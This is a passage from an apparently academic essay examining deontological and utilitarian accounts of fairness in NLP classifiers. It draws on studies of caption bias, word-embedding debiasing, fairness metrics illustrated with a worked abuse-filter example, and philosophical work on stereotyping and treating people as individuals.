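2. So an agent acts ethically only if it can rationally believe that its reasons are consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting likewise.
3. A trained classifier is an agent. Its evidence is its reasons, and its decision is its act.
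4. So an ethical classifier makes the same decision whenever it receives identical evidence, and all other such classifiers make that decision too.
5. The reasons for an act include only the conditions that are necessary and sufficient to justify it.
6. So an ethical classifier uses only evidence that is relevant to its task, and excludes irrelevant evidence that might be a source of bias.
7. A classifier that satisfies steps 4 and 6 pays no attention to *who* it is evaluating.

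This standard explains why Prabhumoye and colleagues favour transparent systems with few inputs.

Steps 1 and 2 come from Hooker, but he would probably reject step 3 for most classifiers. He counts a machine as an agent only if we can reasonably explain its behaviour by reasons that the machine itself gives. His example is a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed and, when asked why, explains that water would worsen the rust in its joints. A mosquito is not an agent, because only chemistry and biology explain its bite. A program that gives a CV a score of 0.43 is closer to the mosquito. A chatbot can offer reasons for a score, but Prabhumoye et al. (2021) themselves object to explanations that a system generates only after reaching its answer.

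Treating the people behind the system as the agent is safer. Kim and colleagues do this with a self-driving ambulance, where the software's designer is the agent who decides about the siren. The act is then building or using a classifier, and the reasons are the designer's or the company's. On this view, the evidence inside the classifier is not a set of reasons, and the rule no longer follows from the principle in the way step 3 suggests.

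Step 4 also leaves out the central question of the generalisation principle, which is whether the agent's reasons would still hold if everyone acted on them. A thief can consistently steal a watch whenever he wants one and can get away with it, but if everyone did the same, shops would install alarms and he could no longer get away with it. Hooker's universality concerns who acts, whereas step 7 concerns who is affected. A judge who gives poor defendants longer sentences, and thinks every other judge should too, is impartial between judges but not between defendants.

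Requiring all classifiers to agree is too strict. Two classifiers trained on different film reviews will disagree about some lukewarm ones, and that disagreement doesn't wrong anyone. Prabhumoye and colleagues left the requirement out when they restated the generalisation principle in 2021.

### Why consistency is not enough

A classifier that involves no randomness is a function *f* from evidence to decisions. For any two sets of evidence E₁ and E₂,

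if E₁ = E₂, then *f*(E₁) = *f*(E₂).

A deterministic classifier always gives the same decision on the same evidence, so it satisfies the consistency requirement even if it is biased. Suppose a classifier reads an applicant's CV and gender and rejects all women. A man and a woman with the same CV can get different decisions, but their evidence differs because it includes gender. Two women with the same CV are both rejected, so the classifier is consistent. Only systems with a random element fail the requirement, such as one that draws lots between equally good applicants, which many people would consider fair.

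The moral judgement therefore depends entirely on the relevance requirement, and "relevant" has more than one meaning. In a statistical sense, evidence is relevant if it improves predictions. If recruiters have favoured men for years, gender helps to predict whom they will hire, even if it does not help to predict who would do the job well. Whether gender is relevant then depends on whether the developer describes the task as imitating the recruiters or as finding good workers.

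Evidence is morally relevant if it is a proper ground for treating someone in a certain way. Prabhumoye and colleagues evidently need this sense of relevance, but it requires an account of which grounds are proper, which the generalisation principle was supposed to provide. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) describes deontological theories as constraints on the actions open to us, and mentions the objection that such theories cannot justify the particular constraints they set. The relevance requirement is vulnerable to the same objection.

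Kim and colleagues' demand for an agent's most general reasons also excludes details, but only those irrelevant to the agent's own justification. If an employer rejects people because they are women, gender is central to his justification. The demand helps us state his reasons accurately, but it can't show that they are bad.

### When it helps to know who is speaking

Deciding what is relevant can be hard even when nobody intends to discriminate. In *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*, Tatman (2017) checked by hand the automatic captions on videos of 80 people reading out words whose pronunciation varies by region, such as "caramel" and "lawyer". The speakers were eight men and eight women from each of California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland. Tatman calculated each speaker's word error rate, which is roughly the share of words that the captions get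 wrong. The rate was higher for women than for men, and higher for Scots than for Americans or New Zealanders. The gap between women and men was widest in New Zealand and New England, and women did not reliably get better captions than men in any region.

In an earlier analysis of 50 videos by Tatman, YouTube's software captioned 47 per cent of women's words correctly, against 60 per cent of men's, according to the Eticas Foundation, a non-profit that audits algorithms. Tatman and Kasten (2017), in *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech*, found that YouTube's error rates also differed by race, with the lowest average rate for white speakers. Microsoft's rival system showed differences too, but they were not statistically reliable.

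Tatman considered whether women's higher-pitched voices might explain the gap. A recording of one woman, shifted up and down in pitch by as much as 60 hertz, produced nine errors in 434 words, and pitch made no significant difference. This experiment used only one voice and produced too few errors to rule the explanation out. Tatman thought it more likely that the software had been trained on too little speech from some groups, but could not check because Google's system is proprietary. Some public speech collections are unbalanced. In one widely distributed collection, about 69 per cent of the speech comes from men.

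Prabhumoye and colleagues treat the captions as an easy case that both moral theories condemn. They argue that the software is less useful to women and Scots, which a utilitarian must count against it, and that it violates the generalisation principle by incorporating "superfluous information about speakers". The first point is sound, but Tatman's study doesn't support the second. It suggests something closer to the opposite, that the software had too little information about how some people talk. One remedy Tatman mentions is to give it more, by including where a speaker comes from or by using separate models for women and men. The relevance requirement, as Prabhumoye and colleagues apply it, would forbid this. Yet accent is surely relevant to recognising words, since the same sound can belong to different words in different accents.

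The two theories lead to different judgements of an experiment with written text. Hovy (2015), in *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, used customer reviews from five countries on the website Trustpilot. Hovy trained one classifier on men's reviews and another on women's, and compared them with a classifier trained on a mixture. Hovy then repeated the comparison with reviewers under 35 and over 45. The classifiers had to label a review as positive, neutral or negative, identify its topic, or predict the reviewer's age (when gender was known) or gender (when age was known). Hovy measured performance with F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a system assigns a wrong label or misses a case.

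| Task | Mixed | Separate by gender | Mixed | Separate by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, neutral or negative | 61.92 | 62.16 | 55.89 | 56.44 |
| Topic | 55.95 | 56.43 | 53.22 | 53.26 |
| Reviewer's other attribute | 59.15 | 59.53 | 57.05 | 57.59 |

The average gains were small, from 0.04 to 0.55 points. Hovy compared 30 individual pairs of scores, and the separate classifiers were significantly better in eight. They were worse in seven, and one of these differences was significant: sorting German reviews by topic using age.

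Prabhumoye and colleagues conclude that Hovy's method violates the generalisation principle, because two people who submit the same text may get different predictions. They think a utilitarian would accept it, because a more accurate system benefits more people. Neither conclusion is secure. Hovy's premise is that groups use language differently, so the same words can be evidence of different things depending on who wrote them. Someone who wants to treat people equally might therefore want the classifier to use information about who wrote a review. Hovy also warns that treating language as uniform can disadvantage minorities whose usage differs from the norm. The abuse filter that penalises African-American English is an example.

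A utilitarian has to consider more than accuracy. Card and Smith point out that a consequentialist evaluates everything that follows from an act, not only its immediate results. The utilitarian must therefore show that a gain of half a point of F1 outweighs the intrusion of collecting people's gender and the harm of getting it wrong. Hovy had to guess some reviewers' gender from their first names, but did so only when at least 95 per cent of people with that name had the same gender.

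In Hovy's data, women and older people gave more positive ratings on average, so a classifier could have gained accuracy by assuming that a woman's review was favourable. Hovy prevented this by using equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative reviews. Knowing that a reviewer was a woman could then help only with interpreting her words. This suggests a better way to decide which information about a person is relevant. It seems reasonable to call it relevant when it helps us understand what they wrote, and irrelevant when it replaces their words with an expectation about their group. But this distinction comes from thinking about what readers owe to writers, not from the generalisation principle.

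### Taking gender out of word embeddings

The third example in the 2019 paper concerns word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding computed from Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each word. Subtracting one word's list from another's often captures the relation between the words, so that simple arithmetic can solve analogies:

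man − woman ≈ king − queen

The same arithmetic also produced the analogy in the paper's title:

man − woman ≈ computer programmer − homemaker

The researchers generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and showed each to ten American crowd workers. At least five of the ten judged 29 of the analogies (19 per cent) to reflect gender stereotypes.

To remove the stereotypes, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" and calculated the direction *g* along which most of them differ. They then subtracted from each word that ought to be neutral the part of its list that lies along *g*, and rescaled the result to its former length:

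w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally close to both. Afterwards, the crowd workers judged only 6 per cent of the new analogies stereotypical. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the altered one with "physician". Scores on three standard tests of quality barely changed. One rose from 62.3 to 62.4, another fell from 54.5 to 54.1, and the third stayed at 57.0.

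People had to decide which gender associations were relevant, and so which words ought to be neutral, before the algorithm could remove anything. The researchers used dictionary definitions and their own judgement to pick 218 gender-specific words, and a classifier extended the list to 6,449. They deliberately kept some associations, such as the one between women and ovarian cancer. They call the choice of words subjective and say that it should ideally suit the application.

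Prabhumoye and colleagues present Bolukbasi and colleagues' work as a case of principle overriding utility, but they misdescribe it. They call it a "coreference resolution system", a program that works out which person or thing a word refers to, such as whether "she" is the doctor or the nurse. They also report that removing stereotypes reduced its F1 scores by less than 2.0. Bolukbasi and colleagues didn't build such a system or report that loss.

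The description fits *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) much better. This study tested three coreference systems on 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. On sentences that require knowledge of the world, a neural system scored 76.0 when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the occupation and 49.4 when it did not. The researchers then replaced names in the training text with codes, added a copy of the text with the genders swapped, and used the altered embeddings of Bolukbasi and colleagues. These changes almost eliminated the gap, with scores of 63.9 and 62.8. The system's score on ordinary text fell from 67.7 to 66.3.

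Even this small loss had little to do with removing gender. Replacing the names alone lowered the score to 66.4, and also switching to the altered embeddings raised it slightly, to 66.5. A utilitarian would have almost nothing to object to, so the example does not show the two theories in conflict.

Bolukbasi and colleagues argue from consequences, so their own argument is not especially deontological either. They recommend neutrality because of the risk that systems will amplify stereotypes. In their example, a search engine uses the embedding to find computer science students and ranks John's page above Mary's, although the pages differ only in the name. This would make it harder for women to gain recognition and would widen the existing gender gap.

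### Signals that stand in for gender

Even if everyone agrees that gender is irrelevant to a job and a developer deletes it from the data, the remaining data may contain proxies, which are other pieces of information that correlate with gender. For example, recruiters might have hired 30 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women among equally qualified applicants. If women make up 90 per cent of the applicants who mention netball on their CVs and 40 per cent of the rest, the recruiters will have hired 12 per cent of those who mention netball and 22 per cent of everyone else. A screening model trained on these decisions will mark applicants down for mentioning netball, even though its data doesn't include gender.

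Bolukbasi and colleagues knew of this problem and called it indirect bias. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they estimated that gender accounted for 67 per cent of its similarity to "softball". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much of this bias remained after the treatment. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards men and the 500 most towards women, and had an algorithm sort them into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the words' original leanings with 92.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.9 per cent before the treatment.

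In a second experiment, Gonen and Goldberg trained a classifier on 1,000 words and had it guess which gender 4,000 others were associated with before debiasing. It was right 88.9 per cent of the time, and 96.5 per cent with embeddings from a different method, which tries to confine gender to a single number that users can discard. The classifier can still guess the gender because removing the gender direction leaves most words about as close to one another as they were. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg warn that a CV classifier could learn to favour men from such cues while being "oblivious" to gender.

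These experiments used an older technology with one fixed list of numbers per word. Large language models compute a new representation of a word in each context and can process a whole CV, so they have more cues available. Their bias need not run in the traditional direction. In tests by Guey and colleagues, the models' forced choices mostly favoured women, but their free writing contained stereotypes, which a developer who checked only forced choices would miss. A tilt towards women would also violate the relevance requirement, which makes no allowance for the possibility that the tilt is a fair correction.

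Proxies make the relevance requirement hard to apply. A developer can easily delete netball from a CV because it has no bearing on most jobs. But previous job titles, years of experience and fields of study also correlate with gender, and employers have good reasons to look at them. Experience as a nurse, for example, is a strong cue to gender and also a good reason to hire someone as a nurse. A developer who keeps everything relevant will therefore keep many of the proxies, while removing every cue to gender would leave little of the CV. Transparent systems with few inputs make it easier to see which cues a screener uses, but someone still has to decide which are acceptable.

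### A biased CV screener

The classifier rule left out the question of whether an agent's reasons would survive universal adoption. It is worth asking that question directly about a biased system. Suppose that a company trains a screener on its past hiring decisions, discovers that it scores women below equally qualified men, and uses it anyway. The agent is the company, and its action plan has these parts:

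- C₁: the screener makes hiring cheaper.
- C₂: applicants will not notice that it marks women down.
- A: the company uses the screener without correcting it.

If every company with such a screener did the same, employers everywhere would turn away qualified women. Applicants would compare their experiences, and journalists and regulators would start running tests. The company could not rationally believe that C₂ would still be true, so the plan fails the generalisation principle for the same reason that stealing a watch does when the thief expects to get away with it.

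Even this verdict depends on whether people would notice the bias. A rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, and a bias in scores shows only when someone compares many applicants. If all employers had the same bias, there would also be no fair employer to compare them with. A company might therefore argue that universal bias would go unnoticed for a long time, as real biases have.

A more serious problem arises if C₂ is not among the company's reasons. The company cannot remove C₂ by leaving it unstated, since the plan must include whatever the company actually relies on. But suppose that its managers would use the screener even if everyone knew about the bias, because applicants need jobs and would have to apply anyway. Their only reason is then C₁. If every company acted on this reason, the screeners would still make hiring cheaper, so the plan satisfies the principle. The principle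 therefore rules out relying on concealment of the bias, but not the discrimination itself.

The company might instead give a more respectable reason, that the screener finds the best applicants. This reason fails whether or not other companies act on it, because the managers know that the screener underrates women and so cannot rationally believe that its scores identify the best applicants. The generalisation principle does condemn the bias in this case, but only as a mistake about ability.

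Some biased predictions, however, are accurate. In an industry that promotes few women, a screener that predicts which recruits will win promotion could accurately give women low scores. If every firm used it, fewer women would gain the experience that leads to promotion, and the predictions would become more accurate still. A test for self-defeating reasons rules out false promises, because they stop working once everyone makes them, but it would not rule out acting on these predictions, because they work better as more firms do so.

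Kant's test also includes contradiction in the will, which the NLP version leaves out. The managers' policy fails this part if they could not rationally will a world in which every employer screened people this way. Some of their aims depend on earning a living, and they can't be sure they will never need a new job. If they will that employers reject qualified people whenever this saves money, they also will that employers may reject the managers themselves. Kant's example of the comfortable man who resolves never to help anyone is similar. By this reasoning, the shameless company acts wrongly as well as the secretive one.

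A male manager may object that the screener marks down only women, so it would not exclude him. This objection would have some force if he had meant to target women, but he accepted whatever pattern the old decisions contained because correcting it would cost money. Next time, the pattern might disadvantage people of his age, or people with his accent or a gap in their career. His maxim is therefore to let past data exclude qualified people when this saves money, and that can exclude him. The argument is weaker against a male employer who wants to keep women out, because his maxim does not put him at the same risk.

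Contradiction in the will also offers a way to decide which evidence is relevant. A manager can will that employers reject him for lacking a skill the job requires, because he too relies on doctors, drivers and colleagues who can do their work. He cannot as easily will that they reject him for his hobbies or for the prejudices of earlier recruiters. Evidence would then be relevant if you could will employers to use it against you, whatever group you belonged to. This test goes beyond Kant's text and comes close to John Rawls's proposal, which Card and Smith summarise, that we should choose a society's rules as if we did not know our own position in it.

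This account handles proxies better than a list of forbidden attributes, because it applies to netball and nursing experience as readily as to gender. It gives no clear answer about career breaks, which may be evidence of an applicant's recent practice but are mostly taken by women. Two reasonable managers could disagree about whether they would will that employers count such breaks against applicants.

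## Treating people as individuals, and which fairness measures do so

An applicant with a career break may have a simpler complaint than either manager considers, which is that the company should have assessed her as an individual, whatever such breaks show about most people. Mougan and Brand (2023), in *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, base their account of fairness on this kind of complaint. They start from the Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating people merely as means, and make little use of the universal-law test behind the generalisation principle.

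On Kant's view, people's worth does not depend on their particular characteristics. Mougan and Brand infer that a system wrongs people when it judges them by their group's statistics, or changes decisions about them to achieve a desired statistic for the group. In both cases, it puts a collective goal above the person. They borrow an argument from Korsgaard, who holds that anything good must be good *for* someone. Taking something from Eve and giving it to Adam, who would enjoy it more, increases total enjoyment. But it leaves Eve worse off, and the larger total is not necessarily good for anyone.

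Mougan and Brand's main example is a mortgage application. In 2021, the news organisation The Markup reported that a Black couple in North Carolina with high credit scores, six-figure incomes and substantial savings could not get a loan because one of them was a contract worker. Mougan and Brand accept that a bank may use willing customers as a means to profit. But they argue that to treat customers also as ends, the bank must consider an applicant's whole situation and not reduce the person to a type of worker.

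Fairness measures are formulas that compare a system's decisions or errors across groups or individuals. Mougan and Brand relate them to a distinction in US law between disparate treatment, which is intentionally treating people worse because of a protected attribute such as race or sex, and disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others. They match disparate treatment with measures of a model's decisions, which they call deontological because they regard decisions as the model's conduct. They match disparate impact with measures of its errors, which they call utilitarian because they regard errors as consequences. In a 2021 survey by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, they count 14 formal measures of fairness between groups, of which 12 rely on errors. They conclude that the field gives utilitarianism disproportionate weight.

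### Four measures

Let X be the information a system has about a person or a post, Z the group, Y the correct answer, and f(X) the system's decision. For an abuse filter, Y = 1 means a post is abusive, and f(X) = 1 means the filter flags it. P(A | B) is the probability of A given B.

Demographic parity requires the system to make a decision equally often for each group, whatever the correct answers are:

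P(f(X) = 1 | Z = a) = P(f(X) = 1 | Z = b)

Counterfactual fairness compares a real person with an imagined version of the same person. The probability of each decision y must stay the same if this person had belonged to the other group, and if everything that depends on group membership had changed accordingly. Writing X(b) for the information the system would then have had,

P(f(X(a)) = y | X = x, Z = a) = P(f(X(b)) = y | X = x, Z = a)

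Individual fairness requires similar decisions for similar people:

d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · D(x, x′)

Here D is how much two people differ in ways that matter to the task, d is how much the decisions about them differ, and L is a positive constant that limits how large d can be relative to D.

Equal opportunity resembles demographic parity but looks only at people whose correct answer is 1:

P(f(X) = 1 | Y = 1, Z = a) = P(f(X) = 1 | Y = 1, Z = b)

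In lending, this means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to.

Mougan and Brand class the first three as deontological and equal opportunity as utilitarian. Only equal opportunity contains Y, so it alone requires knowing the correct answers. They stress that this matters in practice, because a bank knows whom it rejected but can't easily find out which of those people would have repaid.

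### Two dialects and one filter

To see how far these measures can diverge, suppose a filter screens 100 posts in each of two dialects, with the following results.

| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 20 | 40 |
| Posts flagged | 20 | 40 |
| Abusive posts flagged | 16 | 32 |
| Abusive posts missed | 4 | 8 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 4 | 8 |
| Flag rate | 20% | 40% |
| Recall (share of abusive posts flagged) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
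| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| F1 score | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 84% |

The F1 score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The filter satisfies the formula for equal opportunity because it is equally likely to catch an abusive post in either dialect. It violates demographic parity because it flags twice as many posts in dialect B. It is more accurate for dialect A because more of those posts are harmless, and it leaves most harmless posts alone.

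People who wrote nothing abusive still fare worse in dialect B. The filter flags 4 of the 80 harmless posts in A (5 per cent) and 8 of the 60 in B (13 per cent). Equal opportunity usually concerns decisions that people want, such as loan approvals, and most people want a filter to leave their harmless posts up. If we count that as the opportunity, a harmless post has a 95 per cent chance of staying up in A and an 87 per cent chance in B, so the filter no longer satisfies equal opportunity.

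Better engineering would not necessarily remove this gap. If a share p of a group's posts is abusive, then

share of harmless posts flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

With precision and recall both at 0.8, the rate of wrongful flags is 0.2 × p/(1 − p), which is 0.05 for dialect A and 0.13 for dialect B. If two groups have different rates of abuse, a filter that catches some abuse cannot have the same precision, recall and rate of wrongful flags in both unless every flag is correct. Card and Smith cite several proofs that fairness criteria conflict in this way.

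The platform might equalise the flag rates. Dialect A contains only 20 abusive posts, so raising its flags to 40 would mean flagging at least 20 harmless posts, up from 4. Cutting dialect B to 20 flags would leave at least 20 abusive posts up, compared with 8 before. With 30 flags each, the filter would flag at least 10 harmless posts in A and miss at least 10 abusive ones in B. These minimums assume that the filter chooses perfectly. If it picked the 20 extra posts in A at random, about 19 would be harmless, and accuracy there would fall from 92 to 74 per cent. If it removed 20 flags at random in B, about 16 of them would be correct, and accuracy would fall from 84 to 72 per cent.

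Someone whose harmless post is removed to make two percentages match can object, on Kantian grounds, that the platform has used them merely as a means to a better statistic. Shin (2016), in *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons over Groups*, finds two separate rules in US law's demand that people be treated as individuals. One forbids inferences about people from their membership of protected groups. The other forbids treating people differently for the sake of a group's interests or of equality between groups, and flagging more posts in dialect A seems to breach this second rule. Mougan and Brand do allow some preference for underprivileged groups, because the Formula of Humanity also rules out indifference to people in vulnerable circumstances. That might justify more leniency towards dialect B, but not the removal of harmless posts in dialect A.

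All of this assumes that the labels are right, but labellers are known to misjudge tweets with features of African-American English. Suppose that only 20 posts in dialect B are really abusive and the labellers wrongly marked another 20. At least half of the filter's 40 flags are then mistakes, but the recall and F1 score calculated from these labels are still 0.8. The flag rates do not depend on labels, so the gap between 20 and 40 per cent might be the first sign of a problem. This is a good reason to prefer measures without labels, as Mougan and Brand do, but it concerns the quality of the evidence, and a utilitarian could accept it just as readily.

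### Whether a measure can belong to a theory

Prabhumoye and colleagues (2019) expected deontology to produce results like the filter's equal F1 scores. But F1 scores depend on error counts, so Mougan and Brand would have to call the same result utilitarian.

Card and Smith divide fairness measures in a third way, separating those that restrict a system in advance, without regard to outcomes, from those that require checking outcomes in real data. They find a "deontological flavor" in the restrictions, which include individual fairness, a ban on using the protected attribute, and lotteries that give everyone an equal chance. They put demographic parity in the second category because it specifies what share of each group must receive a loan.

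| Measure | Prabhumoye and colleagues | Card and Smith | Mougan and Brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal F1 scores | Deontological | Not classified | Utilitarian, by implication |
| Equal opportunity | Not classified | Outcome-based | Utilitarian |
| Demographic parity | Not classified | Outcome-based | Deontological |
| Individual fairness | Not classified | Deontological in flavour | Deontological |
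| Counterfactual fairness | Not classified | Not classified | Deontological |

Mougan and Brand's version depends on the idea that an error is a consequence of a decision. This is wrong for an abuse filter, because a post is abusive or harmless before the filter processes it. The consequences come afterwards, when a writer loses an audience or a target is spared an insult, and an error rate measures neither. Repayment of a loan does come after the decision, but a rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the "error" in rejecting them concerns something that did not happen.

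Deontologists also have good reason to care about errors. Punishing an innocent person is a standard example of an act they condemn whatever good it might do, and counting such punishments requires comparing verdicts with the facts. The 13 per cent in dialect B is a count of this kind. Utilitarians, however, have no direct interest in *equal* error rates. They would try to minimise the total harm, and as Card and Smith point out, the total can be the same however unequally the harm is spread. Card and Smith add that even the outcome-based measures are a very restricted kind of consequentialism, because they cover only the people the system judges and only the immediate results, and because using them assumes that one formula captures everything of moral importance.

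Demographic parity is a group statistic, so it is an odd choice for a theory that objects to subordinating people to group statistics. Mougan and Brand seem uneasy about this. In one passage they want evaluators to look beyond "some decision quota (demographic parity)", but in the next section they call the same measure deontological, arguing that a model should not base its predictions on attributes people did not choose. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) had already argued against this in *Beyond Demographic Parity*. They observe that where one group has much better prospects than another, a model can equalise outcomes only by preferring some individuals to others, which violates equal treatment.

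It makes more sense to classify the reason for demanding a fairness measure as utilitarian or Kantian than to classify the measure itself. A utilitarian might want equal flag rates because they would keep a minority's trust in the platform, and a Kantian might want fewer wrongful flags in dialect B because each one wrongs somebody. The Kantian would not be asking for equality itself, because the platform could equalise the rates of wrongful flags by flagging about seven more harmless posts in dialect A, which would wrong more people and help no one in dialect B.

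*Measuring the right thing* (2025) follows roughly this order, choosing a conception of fairness for the context and then deriving a measure from it. For a bank, it arrives at equal false positive rates, a measure based on errors, and adds that this choice very probably serves welfare as well. So if 12 of 14 measures rely on errors, most of them need labels, which is a drawback, but the count is little evidence of how many researchers are utilitarians.

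### What philosophers find wrong with stereotyping

Mougan and Brand's original complaint, that a system can fail to treat someone as an individual, still stands even though their classification fails. Philosophers have discussed at length whether this complaint explains what is wrong with stereotyping, and many doubt that it does.

*Stereotypes and Stereotyping* (Blum, 2004) defines stereotypes as false or misleading generalisations held in a way that makes them largely immune to counterevidence. People who hold a stereotype see the expected trait where it is absent, overlook contrary traits, and think the group more uniform than it is. Blum considers being seen as an individual an important form of acknowledgement, and faults all stereotyping for failing to give it.

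Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, defines stereotyping neutrally, as judging someone by real or apparent group membership, and then tests whether the fault Blum identifies can explain which cases are wrong. The main example is Dewey's, a Philadelphia lunch counter whose managers told staff in 1965 not to serve troublemakers. The staff turned away anyone who looked gay, and protesters handed out leaflets asking that people be judged by how they behaved.

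If treating people as individuals means never judging them by group membership, Dewey's staff did wrong, but so does a lost five-year-old in a supermarket who expects someone in uniform to help her. Beeghly considers a narrower version, on which people do wrong only if their view of someone is closed to change. The child then does nothing wrong, but unfortunately neither do Dewey's staff, if they would have come to see their customers more fully had they met them somewhere else.

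Another proposal, from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, is that we treat people as individuals when we use all the relevant information reasonably available to us. Beeghly gives the counterexample of a man who grew up in a closed sect, rides past the protest on a bus and thinks the protesters are degenerate. He has no better information available, so on this proposal he treats them as individuals, though he plainly wrongs them. The proposal also doesn't explain why we owe this duty to people in particular, since someone who ignores available information about a cup in her cupboard doesn't wrong the cup.

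Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, bases the duty on people's autonomy, their capacity to shape their own lives. Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, sets out two conditions for fulfilling it. Anyone who judges a person must give reasonable weight to relevant, available evidence of the choices by which that person has shaped their life. Anyone who predicts a person's choices must also leave room for the person to choose differently. An employer violates the first condition by rejecting a former prisoner because of his record, despite obvious evidence that he has reformed.

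Eidelson thinks that respect allows us to consider group membership, such as someone's race, provided that we do not treat the person *merely* as a member of the group. The Formula of Humanity similarly forbids treating people *merely* as means. Respect can even require us to consider race. If racial bias has distorted some of the evidence in a college application, an evaluator who ignores the applicant's race will misread what the applicant has achieved.

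This view is more plausible than Mougan and Brand's blanket suspicion of group characteristics. It also gives a reason, which the generalisation principle could not, to let a filter use a writer's dialect to understand a post but not as a substitute for the post. Eidelson's first condition makes this distinction because a post is about as direct an expression of someone's choices as a system will receive.

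Beeghly replies that the man on the bus can satisfy both of Eidelson's conditions. He has no access to the protesters' histories, and he may believe that they freely chose to act on bad desires, in which case he criticises their choices without denying that they can choose. So a failure to treat people as individuals explains at most some wrongful stereotyping, and only with the help of a deeper objection, such as disrespect. This seems right about the man on the bus, but it is a weaker objection to Eidelson's account of language systems. A filter has access to the post and a CV screener has access to the CV, so their makers can rarely say that the relevant evidence was unavailable.

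Puddifoot's *Book Review* (2026) describes the broader theory in Beeghly's 2025 book, *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?* On this theory, prejudice, harm, disrespect, inequality, lost freedom and the failure to individualise tend to occur together, but none of them is present in every case of wrongful stereotyping. Puddifoot finds the book compelling but doubts that this "radical pluralism" can settle disputes. A longer list of possible wrongs gives little help to two people who disagree about whether a remark is disrespectful, or whether its benefits outweigh the disrespect. An auditor turning the list into a test would face the same difficulty.

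### Looking for the wrong in group figures

Suppose that the eight harmless posts flagged in dialect B are sarcastic remarks that would mislead many human readers too. A second filter handles sarcasm correctly but flags eight friendly greetings because their grammar is typical of the dialect. Only the second filter disregards what people wrote because of who they seem to be, but if the two filters agree on everything else, they produce identical tables. Any measure computed from group totals, whether of decisions or errors, is therefore the same for both.

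A system can also satisfy demographic parity without using any information about people. Mougan and Brand accept that a random classifier treats all users equally. A filter that flagged 30 per cent of posts at random would satisfy demographic parity and counterfactual fairness, and also individual fairness if we compare people's chances of being flagged. But its decisions would not depend on what anyone had written, so by Eidelson's first condition it would treat nobody as an individual.

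An algorithm can do well on a fairness measure without treating people as individuals, as Mougan and Brand's second case study shows. When the pandemic prevented A-level exams in 2020, Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm that set students' grades partly from their schools' past results. Mougan and Brand object, convincingly, that it judged students by their predecessors, so that an outstanding student at a weak school could miss the grade she deserved. They also quote a newspaper's comparison of the results, in which 28 per cent of girls and 27 per cent of boys received an A or above. They describe this comparison as closer to deontology because it concerns decisions. By that measure, the algorithm was almost perfectly fair between the sexes, even though it judged students by their predecessors.

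Some stereotyping would not show up in decisions. Beeghly (2021), in *Stereotyping as Discrimination*, argues that we can wrongfully discriminate in thought, even if we keep our views to ourselves. If a moderator despised the speakers of dialect B but applied the rules scrupulously, the flag rates would not show it.

Group figures are still worth collecting, because an auditor can use a gap such as 13 against 5 per cent to decide where to look. The two measures that concern individuals come closer to detecting the wrong. For a rough check of counterfactual fairness, the auditor could rewrite a flagged greeting in dialect A and see whether the flag disappears. A strict check would require knowing what the same person would have written after growing up with the other dialect. Nobody knows that, because the person might have chosen a different greeting or had a different friend to greet.

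Individual fairness avoids this speculation but depends on D, the measure of how different two people or posts are. Suppose two greetings have the same meaning in different dialects, and L is 1. If D compares vocabulary, it might put them 0.9 apart, and the filter could then score one 0.05 and the other 0.95 without violating the formula. If D compares meaning and puts them 0.1 apart, the same scores violate it. Card and Smith note how much depends on the choice of similarity measure, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a choice that reflects past privilege can reproduce unfairness. An auditor must already know which differences between people are morally relevant to use the formula, so the formula cannot answer the question left open by the relevance requirement.

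Mougan, State and colleagues compare a model's reasons instead of its decisions. Their method, which also appears in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), uses Shapley values, a technique from game theory that divides a prediction among its inputs. A second classifier then predicts people's groups from these contributions. If it does no better than chance, the model counts as treating the groups equally. In the doctoral thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), Mougan plans to connect the Kantian critique of utilitarianism to this measure of equal treatment. The measure fits deontology better than demographic parity does, because deontologists care about the reasons for an act. However, it would be hard to use on language. Speakers of two dialects use different words, so different words will contribute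 to the filter's scores, and the second classifier could tell the groups apart even if the filter interpreted both dialects perfectly.

People affected by a system may also object to things that a comparison between groups leaves out. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, studied what fairness meant to people with a stake in Kiva, a non-profit that arranges small loans around the world and uses a system to recommend them. They found that comparing how benefits are distributed did not capture everything these people raised, and they drew up a wider set of measures, partly to give Kiva's staff a starting point for discussing how to set up the system.

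Mougan and Brand also recommend procedures such as letting applicants question or appeal a decision. This advice follows more naturally from the Formula of Humanity than their sorting of fairness measures does, because on appeal someone can read the post or look at the couple's savings. An appeal helps only people who find out that a system has judged them and have the time and confidence to object.

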